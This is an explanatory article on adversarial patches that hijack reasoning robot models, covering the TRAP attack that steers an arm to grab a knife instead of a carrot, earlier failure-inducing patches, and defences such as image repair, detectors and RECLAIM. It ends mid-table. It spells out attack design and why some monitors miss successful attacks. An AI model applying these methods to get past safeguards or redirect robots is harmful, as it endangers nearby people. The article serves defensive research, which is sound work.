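# Defending robots against adversarial patches and attacks on their reasoning

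## How reasoning robot models work, and where an attack can enter

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a picture of a cluttered table and the words "pick up the carrot", it outputs the numbers that drive an arm towards the carrot. Reasoning VLAs first produce an intermediate step, called the reasoning chain, which can be a sentence naming the subtask, a box around the object to grasp, or a path for the gripper. This step tends to make the robot more capable, and it lets a person see what the robot is about to do.

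It also gives an attacker a target. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed a printed pattern on a table and got a robot arm to pick up a knife instead of the carrot named in the instruction. They did not change the instruction or the robot's software. Researchers have proposed many defences that might help, though most were designed for other attacks. These defences act at different points between the camera and the motors, so judging them requires knowing what happens at each point.

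### From image to movement

Most VLA models are built on a vision-language model, a network that already answers questions about pictures. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A projection module converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and instruction together. The squares carry no labels, so the model has to learn in training which ones show a carrot and which show a tablecloth, and an attacker can try to undo that distinction.

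The training material consists of demonstrations. Each one, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, combines a series of camera images, the movements that went with them and an instruction stating the goal. The model learns to predict the movements from the rest. With O for the observation (the camera images), I for the instruction and a for the action, the formula that *CAC-VLA* (2026) gives for a standard VLA model comes down to this:

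a = π(O, I)

Here π is the trained network, and a is usually a "chunk", meaning a short run of consecutive movements.

Each movement is typically seven numbers, covering the gripper's change of position, its rotation, and whether it opens or closes. MolmoAct, the model that Lee and colleagues built, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts one bin after another, the way a language model predicts words. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) describes the main alternative, flow matching, in which the model starts from random noise and reshapes it into a whole chunk of movements in a few steps. Because the starting noise is random, the same picture can lead to somewhat different movements on two runs, which is one reason a single video of an attack or a defence proves little.

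Then the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the whole computation runs again in a closed loop. *GraspVLA* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grasping model of the same name takes about 200 milliseconds per pass, or five passes a second. Huang and colleagues measured nearly 1.3 seconds per pass for InstructVLA, which writes its reasoning in sentences.

The loop normally helps the robot correct errors. If the arm drifts to the left, the next picture shows the drift and the next movement can correct it, so the effect of a glitch in one frame mostly disappears. A pattern lying on the table can keep affecting the robot because it is in the next picture too. But the arm changes the view as it moves and may cover part of the pattern, so an attacker who wants the robot to carry out a whole task needs the pattern to work in picture after picture.

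### The reasoning chain

For reasoning VLAs, Huang and colleagues replace the single function with two steps:

R ∼ P(R | O, I)

a ∼ P(a | R, O, I)

The model samples the chain R given the observation and the instruction, then samples the action a given all three. It generates the chain one token (a word fragment or a coded number) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can carry through the rest.

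The instruction appears in both lines, so the action could in principle still follow the user's words when the reasoning chain conflicts with them. Whether it does depends on the model and has to be tested.

Suppose GraspVLA is told to "pick up the carrot" from a table that also holds a knife. The model receives the instruction and pictures from a front and a side camera. It first outputs the coordinates of a box around the carrot in the image, then a grasp pose, which is the position and angle, in the robot's own coordinates, at which the gripper should close. A smaller network called the action expert then uses flow matching to generate a chunk of movements, based on the main model's internal record of the inputs, the box and the grasp pose. The arm moves a little, and the model receives the next pictures.

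Now suppose the box lands on the knife. The robot will then choose a grasp pose for the knife and plan movements to reach it, so it can carry out every later step perfectly and still pick up the wrong object.

Removing the chain as a defence would probably make the robot much worse at grasping objects. Deng and colleagues tested a model without the intermediate steps on a real arm. For objects of kinds that appeared in the robot training data, it grasped the target in 66.6% of trials. Adding the box raised that to 80.0%, and adding the grasp pose raised it to 93.3%. For objects that the model had met only in labelled internet pictures, the corresponding figures were 53.3%, 76.7% and 93.3%. Each figure comes from only about thirty trials, but the gap between the models with and without the chain is large.

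MolmoAct handles the same instruction with a different chain. It starts with a string of 100 tokens that encode a coarse depth map, d, of the scene. It then predicts a path, τ, of one to five points drawn on the camera image. The first point is where the gripper is now, and any others mark where it should be later in the task, so for the carrot the path should end up at the carrot. Last come the action tokens. Lee and colleagues write the procedure as a product, here with O and I for image and instruction:

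P(d, τ, a | O, I) = P(d | O, I) × P(τ | O, I, d) × P(a | O, I, d, τ)

The depth map is much the same whether the user asks for the carrot or the knife, but the path depends on which one they ask for.

MolmoAct also lets the user draw a path directly onto the camera image, which the robot then follows in closed loop. Lee and colleagues present this as a more precise way to steer than words, and it probably is. It also means that the model is designed to let marks in the image direct the arm. *MolmoAct2* (2026) introduces a successor, but Huang and colleagues attacked the original model.

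InstructVLA (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reasons in text. The model writes out what the instruction calls for in the current scene, which for the carrot might be a sentence about grasping the orange vegetable on the left. This adds little for so simple a request, but it helps when the instruction is indirect, as when a user asks for something to clean the table with and the robot has to choose the sponge. On a set of such harder instructions, Yang and colleagues measured a 36.1% gain over acting without the written step.

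After generating the text, InstructVLA produces "latent actions", vectors that people cannot read, and a flow-matching decoder turns them into movements. To save time, the model reuses each piece of text for several movements. Corrupted text would therefore influence more than one movement, but a defender would have to check the text only when it changes.

Huang and colleagues sort these designs by how reasoning connects to control. In an integrated design, such as MolmoAct or GraspVLA, a single model produces both the reasoning chain and the action. In a hierarchical design, a planner writes the chain and hands it to a lower-level controller to carry out. They classify InstructVLA as hierarchical, though they note that it plans and acts within one unified model. A clean hand-over gives a defender an obvious place to inspect the plan before the robot moves. Other models, such as CAC-VLA,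 use hidden vectors as their intermediate step, which a person can't read.

### Where corruption can enter

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) treat a VLA model as a pipeline of vision, reasoning and action, and disturb each stage separately. In the carrot example, the disturbances look like this:

The pixels in the image can change for harmless reasons, such as sensor noise or odd lighting, or because of a pattern that somebody designed.

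An attack on the reasoning chain can replace "carrot" with another object. Trinh and colleagues did this directly in a model that reasons in text, replacing the object named in its chain with a random one from a list of 29. An outsider would need access to the running software to do the same.

An attack on the action changes the robot's movement after the model has finished reasoning, so a person inspecting the reasoning would find nothing wrong. Trinh and colleagues added random noise to the movement numbers of three models. The models still completed at least 76% of tasks when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but 9% or less when it was 0.5.

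An adversarial patch enters at the image. It is a pattern confined to one region of the scene or image and optimised to change a model's output. Huang and colleagues describe its effect with a mask M, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else:

O′ = (1 − M) × O + M × δ

The robot receives the true picture O except inside the patch, where it receives the pattern δ. The attacker controls only the pixels inside the patch, and many patch defences depend on that restriction.

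A patch enters through the image, but it can be aimed at a later step. A reasoning attack changes the reasoning chain in order to change what the robot does. The patch alters the image so that the model puts a box around the knife, and the model then bases the movement on that box. But O appears in both lines of the two-step formula, so a patch can also change the movements directly and leave the correct "carrot" in the chain.

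InstructVLA is a clear example of this second route because its decoder has its own image encoder. When Yang and colleagues removed the decoder's image input, average success in simulation fell from 45.9% to 23.0%, so the decoder relies heavily on the image as well as the plan. A defence that inspects only the reasoning chain therefore covers just one of the two routes.

### What the attacker has, and how to keep score

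Most published attacks on VLA models have been untargeted, meaning they only make the robot fail. A targeted attack makes the robot do a specific thing the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve and usually more harmful. For example, a robot that hands somebody a knife is more dangerous than one that grasps at empty air.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use its gradients to work out how each small change in the pixels would change the output. Anyone can have this access to an open model such as MolmoAct, because Lee and colleagues published its weights, training code and data. An attacker without the weights can prepare a patch on a similar public model and hope that it transfers to the target.

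An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. An attacker who has all the weights of the robot's model may still not know that a monitor is running alongside it. Attackers who don't know about a defence test it only weakly, so results against adaptive attackers are much stronger evidence, but they are scarcer.

The task success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the user's task, and the attack success rate is the share in which it completes the attacker's. The two need not add up to 100%, because a robot that freezes completes neither task. A defence can therefore achieve a low attack success rate even if it stops the robot from doing anything useful.

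Detectors need their own metrics, such as the false alarm rate, which is the share of unattacked cases that a detector flags. Interpreting this rate requires knowing what counts as a case. If a detector checks every pass of a model that runs five times a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per pass produces one false alarm every twenty seconds on average, which is too often for practical use. A rate of 1% per completed task would be tolerable.

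AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly picked attacked case a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC does not depend on any particular alarm threshold, but a working robot needs one, so Trinh and colleagues also compared their detectors at matched false alarm rates.

Most of the numbers come from simulation. LIBERO is a simulated test suite of household-style manipulation tasks. The version that Trinh and colleagues use has four sets of ten tasks, which vary the objects, the spatial layout, the goal and the length of the job. SimplerEnv, also simulated, recreates the settings of large real-robot datasets so that researchers can test models trained on real robots without the hardware. Huang and colleagues ran GraspVLA in LIBERO and the other two models in SimplerEnv because the released version of each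 model works in that suite. Differences between GraspVLA's results and those of the other models are therefore partly due to the test suites.

### Detecting an attack and neutralising it

A defence detects an attack if it raises an alarm, and neutralises it if the robot still completes the user's task safely. Papers on defence often report detection, which readers can easily mistake for neutralisation.

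Suppose a monitor detects that the box is on the knife and stops the arm. This is an improvement, because nobody is handed a knife. But the carrot and the patch are still on the table, so if the robot tries again, it gets the same corrupted picture and the alarm goes off again. The attacker has disabled the robot instead of controlling it. This turns a targeted attack into an untargeted one, which would be enough for some attackers. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the arm is halfway through moving a pan of hot oil.

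Huang and colleagues also propose a detector that compares the reasoning chain with the instruction. They score it by how many attacks it rejects and how many clean cases it lets through. Neither figure measures what the robot does after a rejection.

Trinh and colleagues measured task success with a defence that combined two monitors, one comparing the robot's plan with its action and the other flagging unusual movements. Under their strongest white-box attacks on the image, no weighting of the two monitors raised success above that of the undefended robot. Those attacks altered pixels across the whole image and were not patches aimed at the reasoning chain, so applying the result to reasoning attacks is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because an alarm contains no information about where the carrot is.

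Conversely, a filter that removes the patch from the camera image may let the robot pick up the carrot without anyone learning that there was a patch. The patch will still be there for the next robot, which may not have the filter.

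## How a patch redirects a robot through its reasoning

The first adversarial patches for VLA models made robots fail at their tasks. Much of the defensive work since then has targeted that kind of attack, so a defence can score well without ever being tested against a patch that redirects the robot to a different task.

### Patches that make robots fail

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenVLA, an open model that goes straight from the image and instruction to movements, with no reasoning chain. One of their patches pushed the movement values as far as possible from the correct ones, and another changed the gripper's direction of travel. On the four LIBERO task sets, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks without a patch. A patch of random noise raised that only to 28.3%, so having something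 odd in view did little harm by itself. The most effective designed patch raised it to 100%.

On a real robot arm, the patch that pushed movements to extremes disrupted more than 43% of 100 trials. When the attack worked, the arm moved erratically, and Wang and colleagues considered this a danger to anyone nearby.

They also tested what they call a targeted attack, which held chosen movement numbers at zero so that, for example, the arm moved much less along one axis. This ruins the user's task (holding all three position numbers at zero made every simulated trial fail), but it doesn't help an attacker who wants the robot to fetch the knife.

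Those attacks needed all of OpenVLA's weights. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that needs only the image and text encoders. The patch distorts the image's vectors so that they no longer match the scene or fit the instruction in the usual way. With the patch, OpenVLA failed every task in all four sets.

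Two other models were more resistant. The average failure rate rose from about 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, and from about 15% to 46% for π0, a model from a different family. Both also use images from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may help, though the models differ in other ways too.

The researchers also looked at OpenVLA's attention, which is how heavily the model weighs each part of the image as it processes each word. In a clean scene, attention from the instruction's words focused on the robot arm and the relevant objects, but with the patch in view, it concentrated on the patch.

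An attacker may not need access to the model that controls the robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made patches on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT without using any details of how the second model worked. Task success fell from 98.25% to 5.75% when they made the patch on a copy of OpenVLA trained on simulated tasks, and to 40.25% when the copy was trained on recordings of real robots. The best earlier patches had left success at 41.25% and 65.00% in the same two tests. The attack was presumably easier because OpenVLA-OFT is derived from OpenVLA.

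These attacks are harmful but fairly easy to notice. The arm jerks, wanders or freezes, and the model's attention may concentrate on one square of the image. A monitor for strange movements would have a decent chance of catching them. It would be less likely to catch a robot that moves normally while doing the wrong task. To cause that behavior, the attacker needs a way to give the robot a new goal.

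### When the chain and the instruction disagree

The reasoning chain is an obvious target for a patch, provided that the robot follows it. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does before they built their attack. They let a model write its chain for one task, such as picking up an apple, then replaced the instruction with one for another task, such as picking up a knife, before the model produced its movements. They repeated the swap on every pass as the arm moved. The scene contained no patch, so any change in behaviour came from the conflict between the chain and the new instruction.

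GraspVLA completed the task described in the chain in 94.20% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. Its normal success rate on these tasks was also 94.20%, so the contradictory instruction made no measurable difference. In a second test, Huang and colleagues hid the instruction from the model while it generated movements, so it had only the picture and the chain. GraspVLA still succeeded in 92.60% of trials.

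This is probably largely because GraspVLA is designed only to pick things up. Once the model has a bounding box and a grasp pose, the instruction adds no further information.

MolmoAct behaved quite differently. It completed the chain's task in 12.94% of trials and the instruction's in 16.26%, against a normal success rate of 50.40%. In most trials the robot completed neither task, though Huang and colleagues describe the result as a competition between the chain and the instruction. With the instruction hidden, MolmoAct succeeded in 17.35% of trials, so its chain alone isn't enough to run the robot well.

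Completion rates miss cases where the arm heads for one object and then fumbles, so Huang and colleagues also scored the path of the arm:

Score = (s_A − s_B) / (s_A + s_B)

Here s_A measures how closely the arm's path resembles the one for the chain's task, and s_B does the same for the instruction's task. The comparison allows for differences in speed along the path. A score near 1 means the arm followed the chain, a score near −1 means it followed the instruction, and 0 means its path was equally close to both. GraspVLA averaged 0.53. MolmoAct and InstructVLA each averaged about 0.05, with scores spread widely on both sides of zero.

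Corrupting the reasoning chain therefore gives an attacker nearly full control of GraspVLA but much less control of the other two models. An attack that works on all three has to change more than the chain.

### The TRAP attack

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a pattern in the scene but cannot change the user's instruction. The attacker has the model's weights and knows which objects the task involves, but not where they will be on the table. The attacker tries to make the model produce the reasoning chain and movements it would normally produce if the user had asked for the object the attacker chose. TRAP differs from the earlier attacks because it targets both the reasoning chain and the movements.

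The attack targeted only certain parts of the chain. It targeted the path but not the task-independent depth map in MolmoAct, the box but not the grasp pose in GraspVLA, and the sentence naming the subtask in InstructVLA.

Huang and colleagues ran five tasks in each simulator and made one patch per task, using 25 arrangements of the objects. They then tested each patch on those arrangements and on ten new ones. For comparison they ran a patch of random noise, a patch aimed only at the movements, and a patch aimed only at the chain. The attack success rates were as follows:

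| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% | 1.56% |
| Aimed at movements only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0.00% | 5.48% |
| Aimed at the chain only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% | 40.86% |
| Aimed at both (TRAP) | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% | 52.54% |
| TRAP, new arrangements | 48.00% | 31.60% | 75.20% | 51.60% |

The result is clearest for GraspVLA, where a patch aimed at its reasoning chain made the robot do the attacker's task in more than two thirds of trials, while a patch aimed at its movements never did. This fits the swap experiment, where GraspVLA's movements followed its chain regardless of the instruction.

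On MolmoAct, the movement-only patch made the arm veer towards the attacker's object, but the arm rarely completed the attacker's task. The path score, now measured between the attacker's task and the user's, rose from −0.38 with random noise to 0.13. Adding the chain as a target raised completion to almost half of all trials. That is close to MolmoAct's normal performance, since it completed 50.40% of its tasks in clean conditions, though on the larger set of ten tasks that Huang and colleagues used for the swap experiment.

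InstructVLA is the exception, and it matters for defence. The chain-only patch made the model write the attacker's subtask, but the robot kept repeating the same movements and completed the attacker's task in 4.03% of trials, barely better than with random noise. When the patch also targeted the movements, success rose to 33.71%. The chain-only patch may have failed partly because InstructVLA's movement decoder processes the image directly.

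A corrupted chain doesn't prove that the attacker controls the robot, so testing a defence by counting corrupted chains will overstate the harm to a model like InstructVLA. A defence may also do well against chain-only patches just because the attack is weak.

The difference also shows inside the model. Huang and colleagues plotted InstructVLA's internal vectors in two dimensions. The vectors formed a cluster well away from the normal ones under the chain-only patch, but stayed much closer to normal under the full attack, even though this was the attack that worked. The plot is weak evidence because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, but it suggests that checking for abnormal internal activity could miss successful attacks.

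The patch also shifted MolmoAct's attention. In an example where the user asked for an orange and the attacker wanted a coke can, attention moved from the orange to the can. Xu and colleagues' patches had pulled OpenVLA's attention onto the patches themselves, whereas MolmoAct's attention looked like what a defender would expect from a robot told to fetch a coke can.

### How far the attack reaches

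Moving the objects into arrangements that the attacker had never used lowered the attack's average success by less than one point. The average path score fell more, from 0.33 to 0.24, so the robot reached the same result by less faithful routes.

A patch has to be big enough to work. With small patches, MolmoAct mostly did what the user asked. With somewhat larger ones, the robot hardly moved, and it turned to the attacker's object only when the patch was larger still. A defence that weakens a patch without removing it might therefore leave the robot barely moving, but this is a guess, because weakening a large patch may not have the same effect as shrinking it. Huang and colleagues also found that covering part of the patch sharply weakened the attack, while rewording the instruction had mixed effects.

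The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user will ask for. Huang and colleagues tried to make a single patch that would produce the same behaviour whatever the instruction. When the instructions concerned objects on the table, this patch succeeded in 0.7% of trials on MolmoAct, 6.0% on GraspVLA and 25.0% on InstructVLA. When the instructions had nothing to do with the scene, its success rates rose to 35.7%, 21.0% and 65.0%. A clear request for something visible seems to make the robot harder to redirect. Having to predict the request seriously limits the attack in a home where people ask for many different things, but matters much less for a robot that does the same job all day.

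Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker doesn't have the exact model. A patch made on one version of MolmoAct succeeded in 48.05% of trials on that version and in 18.39% on the same model without a later round of training. For InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33.10% to 9.20% when the target was a variant that also receives the robot's joint and gripper state. Both tests used closely related models, and Huang and colleagues leave transfer between differently built models to future work. Lu and colleagues found that untargeted patches transfer better, which makes sense because causing any failure is easier than making a robot pick up one particular knife.

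An attack that works one time in five is still a threat if the attacker can wait for it to succeed. Robot builders often start from a public model and train it further on their own data, as Huang and colleagues point out, so the attacker may well have a closely related model on which to develop the attack.

### On a real table

The physical tests used GraspVLA on a real arm, in the carrot-and-knife scene. With the patch lying uncovered on the table, at least one reasoning step changed in 13 of 15 trials. The robot completed the attacker's task in 5 of the 15.

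That is 33%, compared with 75.84% in simulation, though the tasks were different. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

In eight of the 13 trials where the attack affected the robot's reasoning, the robot still didn't deliver the knife. Huang and colleagues give two main causes. In some trials, large arm movements changed the camera view so much that it no longer resembled the images the attacker had prepared for, and the random starting noise in GraspVLA's movement generator made this worse. In others, the model drew its box around the patch itself, and they suspect this happened because the pattern had come to look somewhat like the knife.

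This makes a detector's job somewhat easier, because the attack has to keep working over many passes, giving a monitor that examines every chain many chances to detect it. A box around a patch of tablecloth is also easier to flag than a box around a real knife. The same numbers complicate scoring, because some alarms would go off in trials where the attacker was going to fail anyway.

Huang and colleagues then enlarged the pattern into a tablecloth and put the objects on top of it. They ran 50 trials with each of two designs. The robot completed the attacker's task 19 times (38%) with the first design and nearly as often, 17 times (34%), with the second, which looked more like an ordinary picture. A defence that relies on somebody noticing a strange object on the table therefore probably offers little protection. The attack also worked in a scene where the user asked for a computer mouse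 and the robot went for the scissors.

These results all concern short pick-and-place tasks. Open reasoning VLAs are still poor at long tasks without task-specific training, so nobody has shown that a patch can steer one through a ten-step task. The numbers above will become outdated as the models improve, and more capable robots will also be better at carrying out the attacker's task.

### Editing the chain by hand

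A patch changes both the image and the model's written reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the changed reasoning. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) edited only the reasoning and left the image unchanged. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short passage about the scene and the next motion before each sequence of ten movements.

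Their edit again replaces object names and leaves every other word in place. They applied it to the instruction, to the chain, or to both, on ten simulated tasks that share a single scene. Since the drawer, stove, bowl and bottle are always there, the picture can't tell the robot which task to do. Only words can. Each row below covers 600 trials:

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Task success |
|---|---|---|
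| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Corrupting the reasoning chain alone lowered DeepThinkVLA's success rate on the user's task by 20.8 percentage points. The robot still did the task three times out of four, so DeepThinkVLA depends far less on its chain than GraspVLA does.

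The 76.5% figure is probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack, because many of the substituted names referred to things that were not in the scene, and a real attacker would always choose an object that is present. Trinh and colleagues watched five trials in which the instruction was to turn on the stove. When the edited chain named a basket, a moka pot or some milk, none of which was there, the robot turned on the stove anyway. Both times the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, the robot went for it. In one of those trials, the edited step was to turn the knob on the cream cheese, and the robot tried to. Five trials of one task prove very little, however.

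The last row of the table shows the test that Trinh and colleagues planned in advance as their main one. They gave the robot a wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning chain that the model would have written for the right one. Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3% overall and improved on all ten tasks, though the gains varied widely. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, while success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose from zero to 10.0%.

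They predicted that a correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. It fell 38 points short, and they report the prediction as falsified. Part of the shortfall could come from giving the model two conflicting texts, and part from inserting the chain in a way that differed slightly from how the model reads its own. They did not measure how either affected task success.

These trials are the closest thing so far to evidence that repairing a reasoning chain can rescue a robot, but they don't show that it would defend against patches. The image in the trials was clean and the instruction was wrong, whereas a patch attack corrupts the image and leaves the instruction correct. If a defender restored the word "carrot" to the chain, the model would still receive an image containing the patch. A person or system would also have to know what the correct chain is.

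The reasoning chain also matters less when the scene gives the robot few sensible choices. In earlier runs across all four LIBERO sets, the same edit to the chain lowered performance by 19.3 points on these ten tasks and by between 3.2 and 6.2 points on the other three sets. A table with a carrot and a knife, where the robot could sensibly pick up either, is closer to the ten tasks that were more vulnerable.

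People who build text-reasoning models often present the readable chain of reasoning as a safety feature because a person can inspect and correct it. Trinh and colleagues found that such corrections work, at least in part, but that the chain is open to corruption in the same way. A patch reaches the chain through the camera, without access to the robot's software. Huang and colleagues conclude that making a robot's reasoning visible does not automatically make it safe.

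### A sensible plan for the wrong task

Some attacks leave a model's reasoning intact but change the information it starts from. *AdvEDM* (2025) describes an attack on vision-language models that plan for robots and self-driving cars. One variant makes the model miss a real object, and the other makes it perceive an object that isn't there. Both preserve the meaning of the rest of the scene because, according to *AdvEDM*, cruder attacks corrupt so much of the image that it no longer fits the planner's task, and the planner returns an invalid answer that causes no movement. When only one object is changed, the planner reasons correctly from a false premise and returns a valid plan, such as driving on because it can't see a pedestrian. The attack was described for planners rather than VLA models that output movements, so how well it would carry over to GraspVLA or MolmoAct is an open question.

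TRAP at its most successful has the same quality. Once GraspVLA's bounding box is on the knife, everything the robot does is competent, and somebody who hadn't heard the request would think it was working well. Tests for garbled reasoning or clumsy movement would miss the attack, because the reasoning is fluent and the movement is smooth. Comparing the reasoning chain with the movement would also miss it, since the attack targets both and they agree. But the robot's behavior still conflicts with the instruction, because the user said "carrot" and nothing the robot is doing involves a carrot. Huang and colleagues base their own detector on this conflict.

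## Cleaning the camera image before the model sees it

Both routes from a patch to the robot's movements begin with the camera image. A defence that removed the pattern from the image before the model processed it would block both routes and let the robot continue the user's task.

*Detect and Suppress* (2026) divides existing defences for VLA models into those that preprocess the image and those that fine-tune the model, as Xu and colleagues did with the vision encoder. Preprocessing is easier to adopt because a robot's owner can add it without retraining the model. But the published tests used patches that make robots fail, attacks on image-recognition systems, or harmless clutter, and none used TRAP.

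### Changing the whole image

The simplest preprocessing applies one operation to the entire picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, bit-depth reduction reduces the number of shades of each colour, and added noise masks small differences between pixels. All four take little compute and can be applied without knowing where the patch is.

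Wang and colleagues tried all four on OpenVLA and found that their attack "bypasses most defense strategies". The harshest settings they list are JPEG quality 10 and 8 shades per colour instead of 256, which would spoil the picture even for a person.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a patch that made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of simulated tasks. Moderate JPEG compression lowered the failure rate only to 79.2%, and blurring the image lowered it only to 80.2%.

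*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called DURA, whose patches look like ordinary pictures and make the robot arm freeze or push forward. With the camera image compressed to JPEG quality 10, OpenVLA still failed 90% of its tasks, and π0-FAST, a relative of π0, failed all of them. Coarser colours and added noise left the failure rates at 98% to 100%.

Compression that severe might make a robot fail even without a patch, so the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the patches still worked. Han and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot's movements matched the one the attacker wanted. That share stayed close to its undefended level in most conditions, so the patches mostly still controlled the robot's movements.

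Operations applied to the whole image, such as compression, work better against attacks that change every pixel slightly than against patches. A patch can use any colour at full strength within its region, and a bold pattern survives compression much as a road sign does.

TRAP would probably survive blur and compression too. Huang and colleagues smoothed their patches to make them less conspicuous, which cut the measured share of fine detail from 0.283 to 0.004, and they report that the smooth patches still worked. Blur and compression mostly remove fine detail, so they would have little effect on these patches. This is an inference, because the TRAP experiments did not include either operation.

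### Finding the patch and repairing it

A more careful method locates the patch and changes only that part of the image. *PAD* (2024) looks for two signs of a patch. First, the pixels around a patch do little to predict the pixels inside it, whereas in an ordinary part of the image, such as a table edge, pixels help to predict their neighbors. Second, a patch often differs from the rest of the image in quality, which a program can detect by compressing the image and measuring what changed. PAD combines both signs into a map of suspicious areas, sharpens their outlines with a segmentation network (one that traces the edges of objects), and blacks them out.

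*PAD* reports that in digital tests, where researchers paste the patch straight into the image file, a difference in image quality tends to be a better sign of the patch than a mismatch with its surroundings. A printed patch passes through the same lens and sensor as everything around it, so the quality difference shrinks and the mismatch becomes more useful. PAD's results with pasted patches in simulation may therefore overstate how well it would work on a real table.

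*DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, to locate the patch and then regenerate only that area. A short tuning stage adapts the text prompts that guide the model. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), an extended account of the same method, shows why adding noise to the whole picture and letting the model remove it fails. The patch survives a little noise, and enough noise to destroy it also damages the layout of the scene.

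*DIFFender* reports better protection for image classifiers than the methods it was compared with. JPEG compression and smoothing did much worse once the attacker took them into account, which is another reason not to rely on them.

Image repair has to be more precise for a robot than for a classifier, because the robot has to put its gripper in the right place, not just name what is in the picture. A repair that looks convincing could still move the edge of a bowl by a centimetre or fill the gap with an object that doesn't exist. The robot also needs a new repair for every picture, and the repairs have to be consistent as the arm moves.

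### Testing repairs on the robot's own model

Unlike PAD and DIFFender, BYOVLA checks how the robot's model responds to the picture before repairing it (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*). A separate vision-language model identifies which parts of the scene are irrelevant to the task. BYOVLA then slightly alters each of these regions and measures how much the robot's predicted movements change. If they change a lot, it paints over the region or recolours it.

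Hancock and colleagues built BYOVLA to deal with clutter, which lowered task success by up to 40% in their experiments on real robots. With BYOVLA, the robots performed nearly as well as they did without the clutter. The experiments did not include attacks.

Using a separate model to classify what is relevant would help against a reasoning attack, because the hijacked model doesn't control that classification. For the instruction "pick up the carrot", the separate model should class both the tablecloth and the knife as irrelevant, and painting over the knife might be enough to stop the attack. But the robot would then be unable to see a sharp object near its gripper. The patch could also mislead the separate model, though the transfer results for TRAP suggest that this would be harder.

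*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenVLA's own attention and predicted movements, rather than a separate model, to find the patch and choose a repair. It requires no retraining, but it needs the arm's joint angles and shape, the camera's position, and some normal images for calibration.

RECLAIM starts with an attention map. OpenVLA's vision encoder weighs some squares of the image more heavily than others, and RECLAIM tracks these weights over time. For each square it computes:

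S = μ / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the running average of the attention the square receives, σ is how much that attention fluctuates, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A square scores highly if it attracts attention steadily. A patch does this, but the carrot and the gripper can too.

To avoid flagging the robot itself, RECLAIM uses the joint angles to work out where the arm and gripper appear in the picture. It multiplies each square's score by exp(−G), where G is 0 for a square well away from the arm and 1 for a square the arm fully covers, so a fully covered square keeps about 37% of its score. RECLAIM then draws boxes around up to five areas that still stand out.

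RECLAIM then makes trial edits to the picture. It can treat a box in nine ways, such as blending it with grey, blurring it, or inpainting it (filling it in from the surrounding pixels). This allows up to 45 new edited copies. RECLAIM runs the unchanged OpenVLA on these copies and compares the results with those for the original.

An edit qualifies only if the box was attracting substantial attention and the edit reduces that attention. Hiding the carrot would also reduce attention to its box, so the method also requires that a different type of edit to the same box leave attention similarly distributed over the rest of the scene. This may not protect the carrot, since two ways of hiding it might redistribute attention similarly.

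RECLAIM ranks the qualifying edits by this score:

J = r + 0.3 × ΔH / (s + |ΔH|)

The first term, r, is the fraction of the box's attention that the edit removes. If the box had 40% of all attention before the edit and 10% after, r is 0.75. The second term depends on the change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible movements. ΔH is how much the edit lowers the entropy, and s is a scale set from normal images. An edit gets a bonus of up to 0.3 if it makes OpenVLA more certain about its next movement, or a penalty of up to 0.3 if it makes it less certain.

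If the best edit fails the final safety checks, RECLAIM passes the original image to the model unchanged. It repeats the full search every 20 control steps. Between searches, it keeps the chosen edit as long as the arm hasn't moved into the box and the model still outputs valid movements. It also stores up to three recently edited boxes for up to 120 steps and rescores their edits at each full search, so an edit that worked before the arm moved can compete with new ones.

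### How well RECLAIM works, and what it costs

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 240 trials for each type of patch and 80 trials with no patch. The main attack was the patch from Wang and colleagues that pushes movements to extremes. Two harmless patches served as controls, one plain grey and one with the adversarial patch's pixels scrambled. Task success came out as follows:

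| What is in the picture | All tasks, no defence | All tasks, RECLAIM | Long tasks, no defence | Long tasks, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
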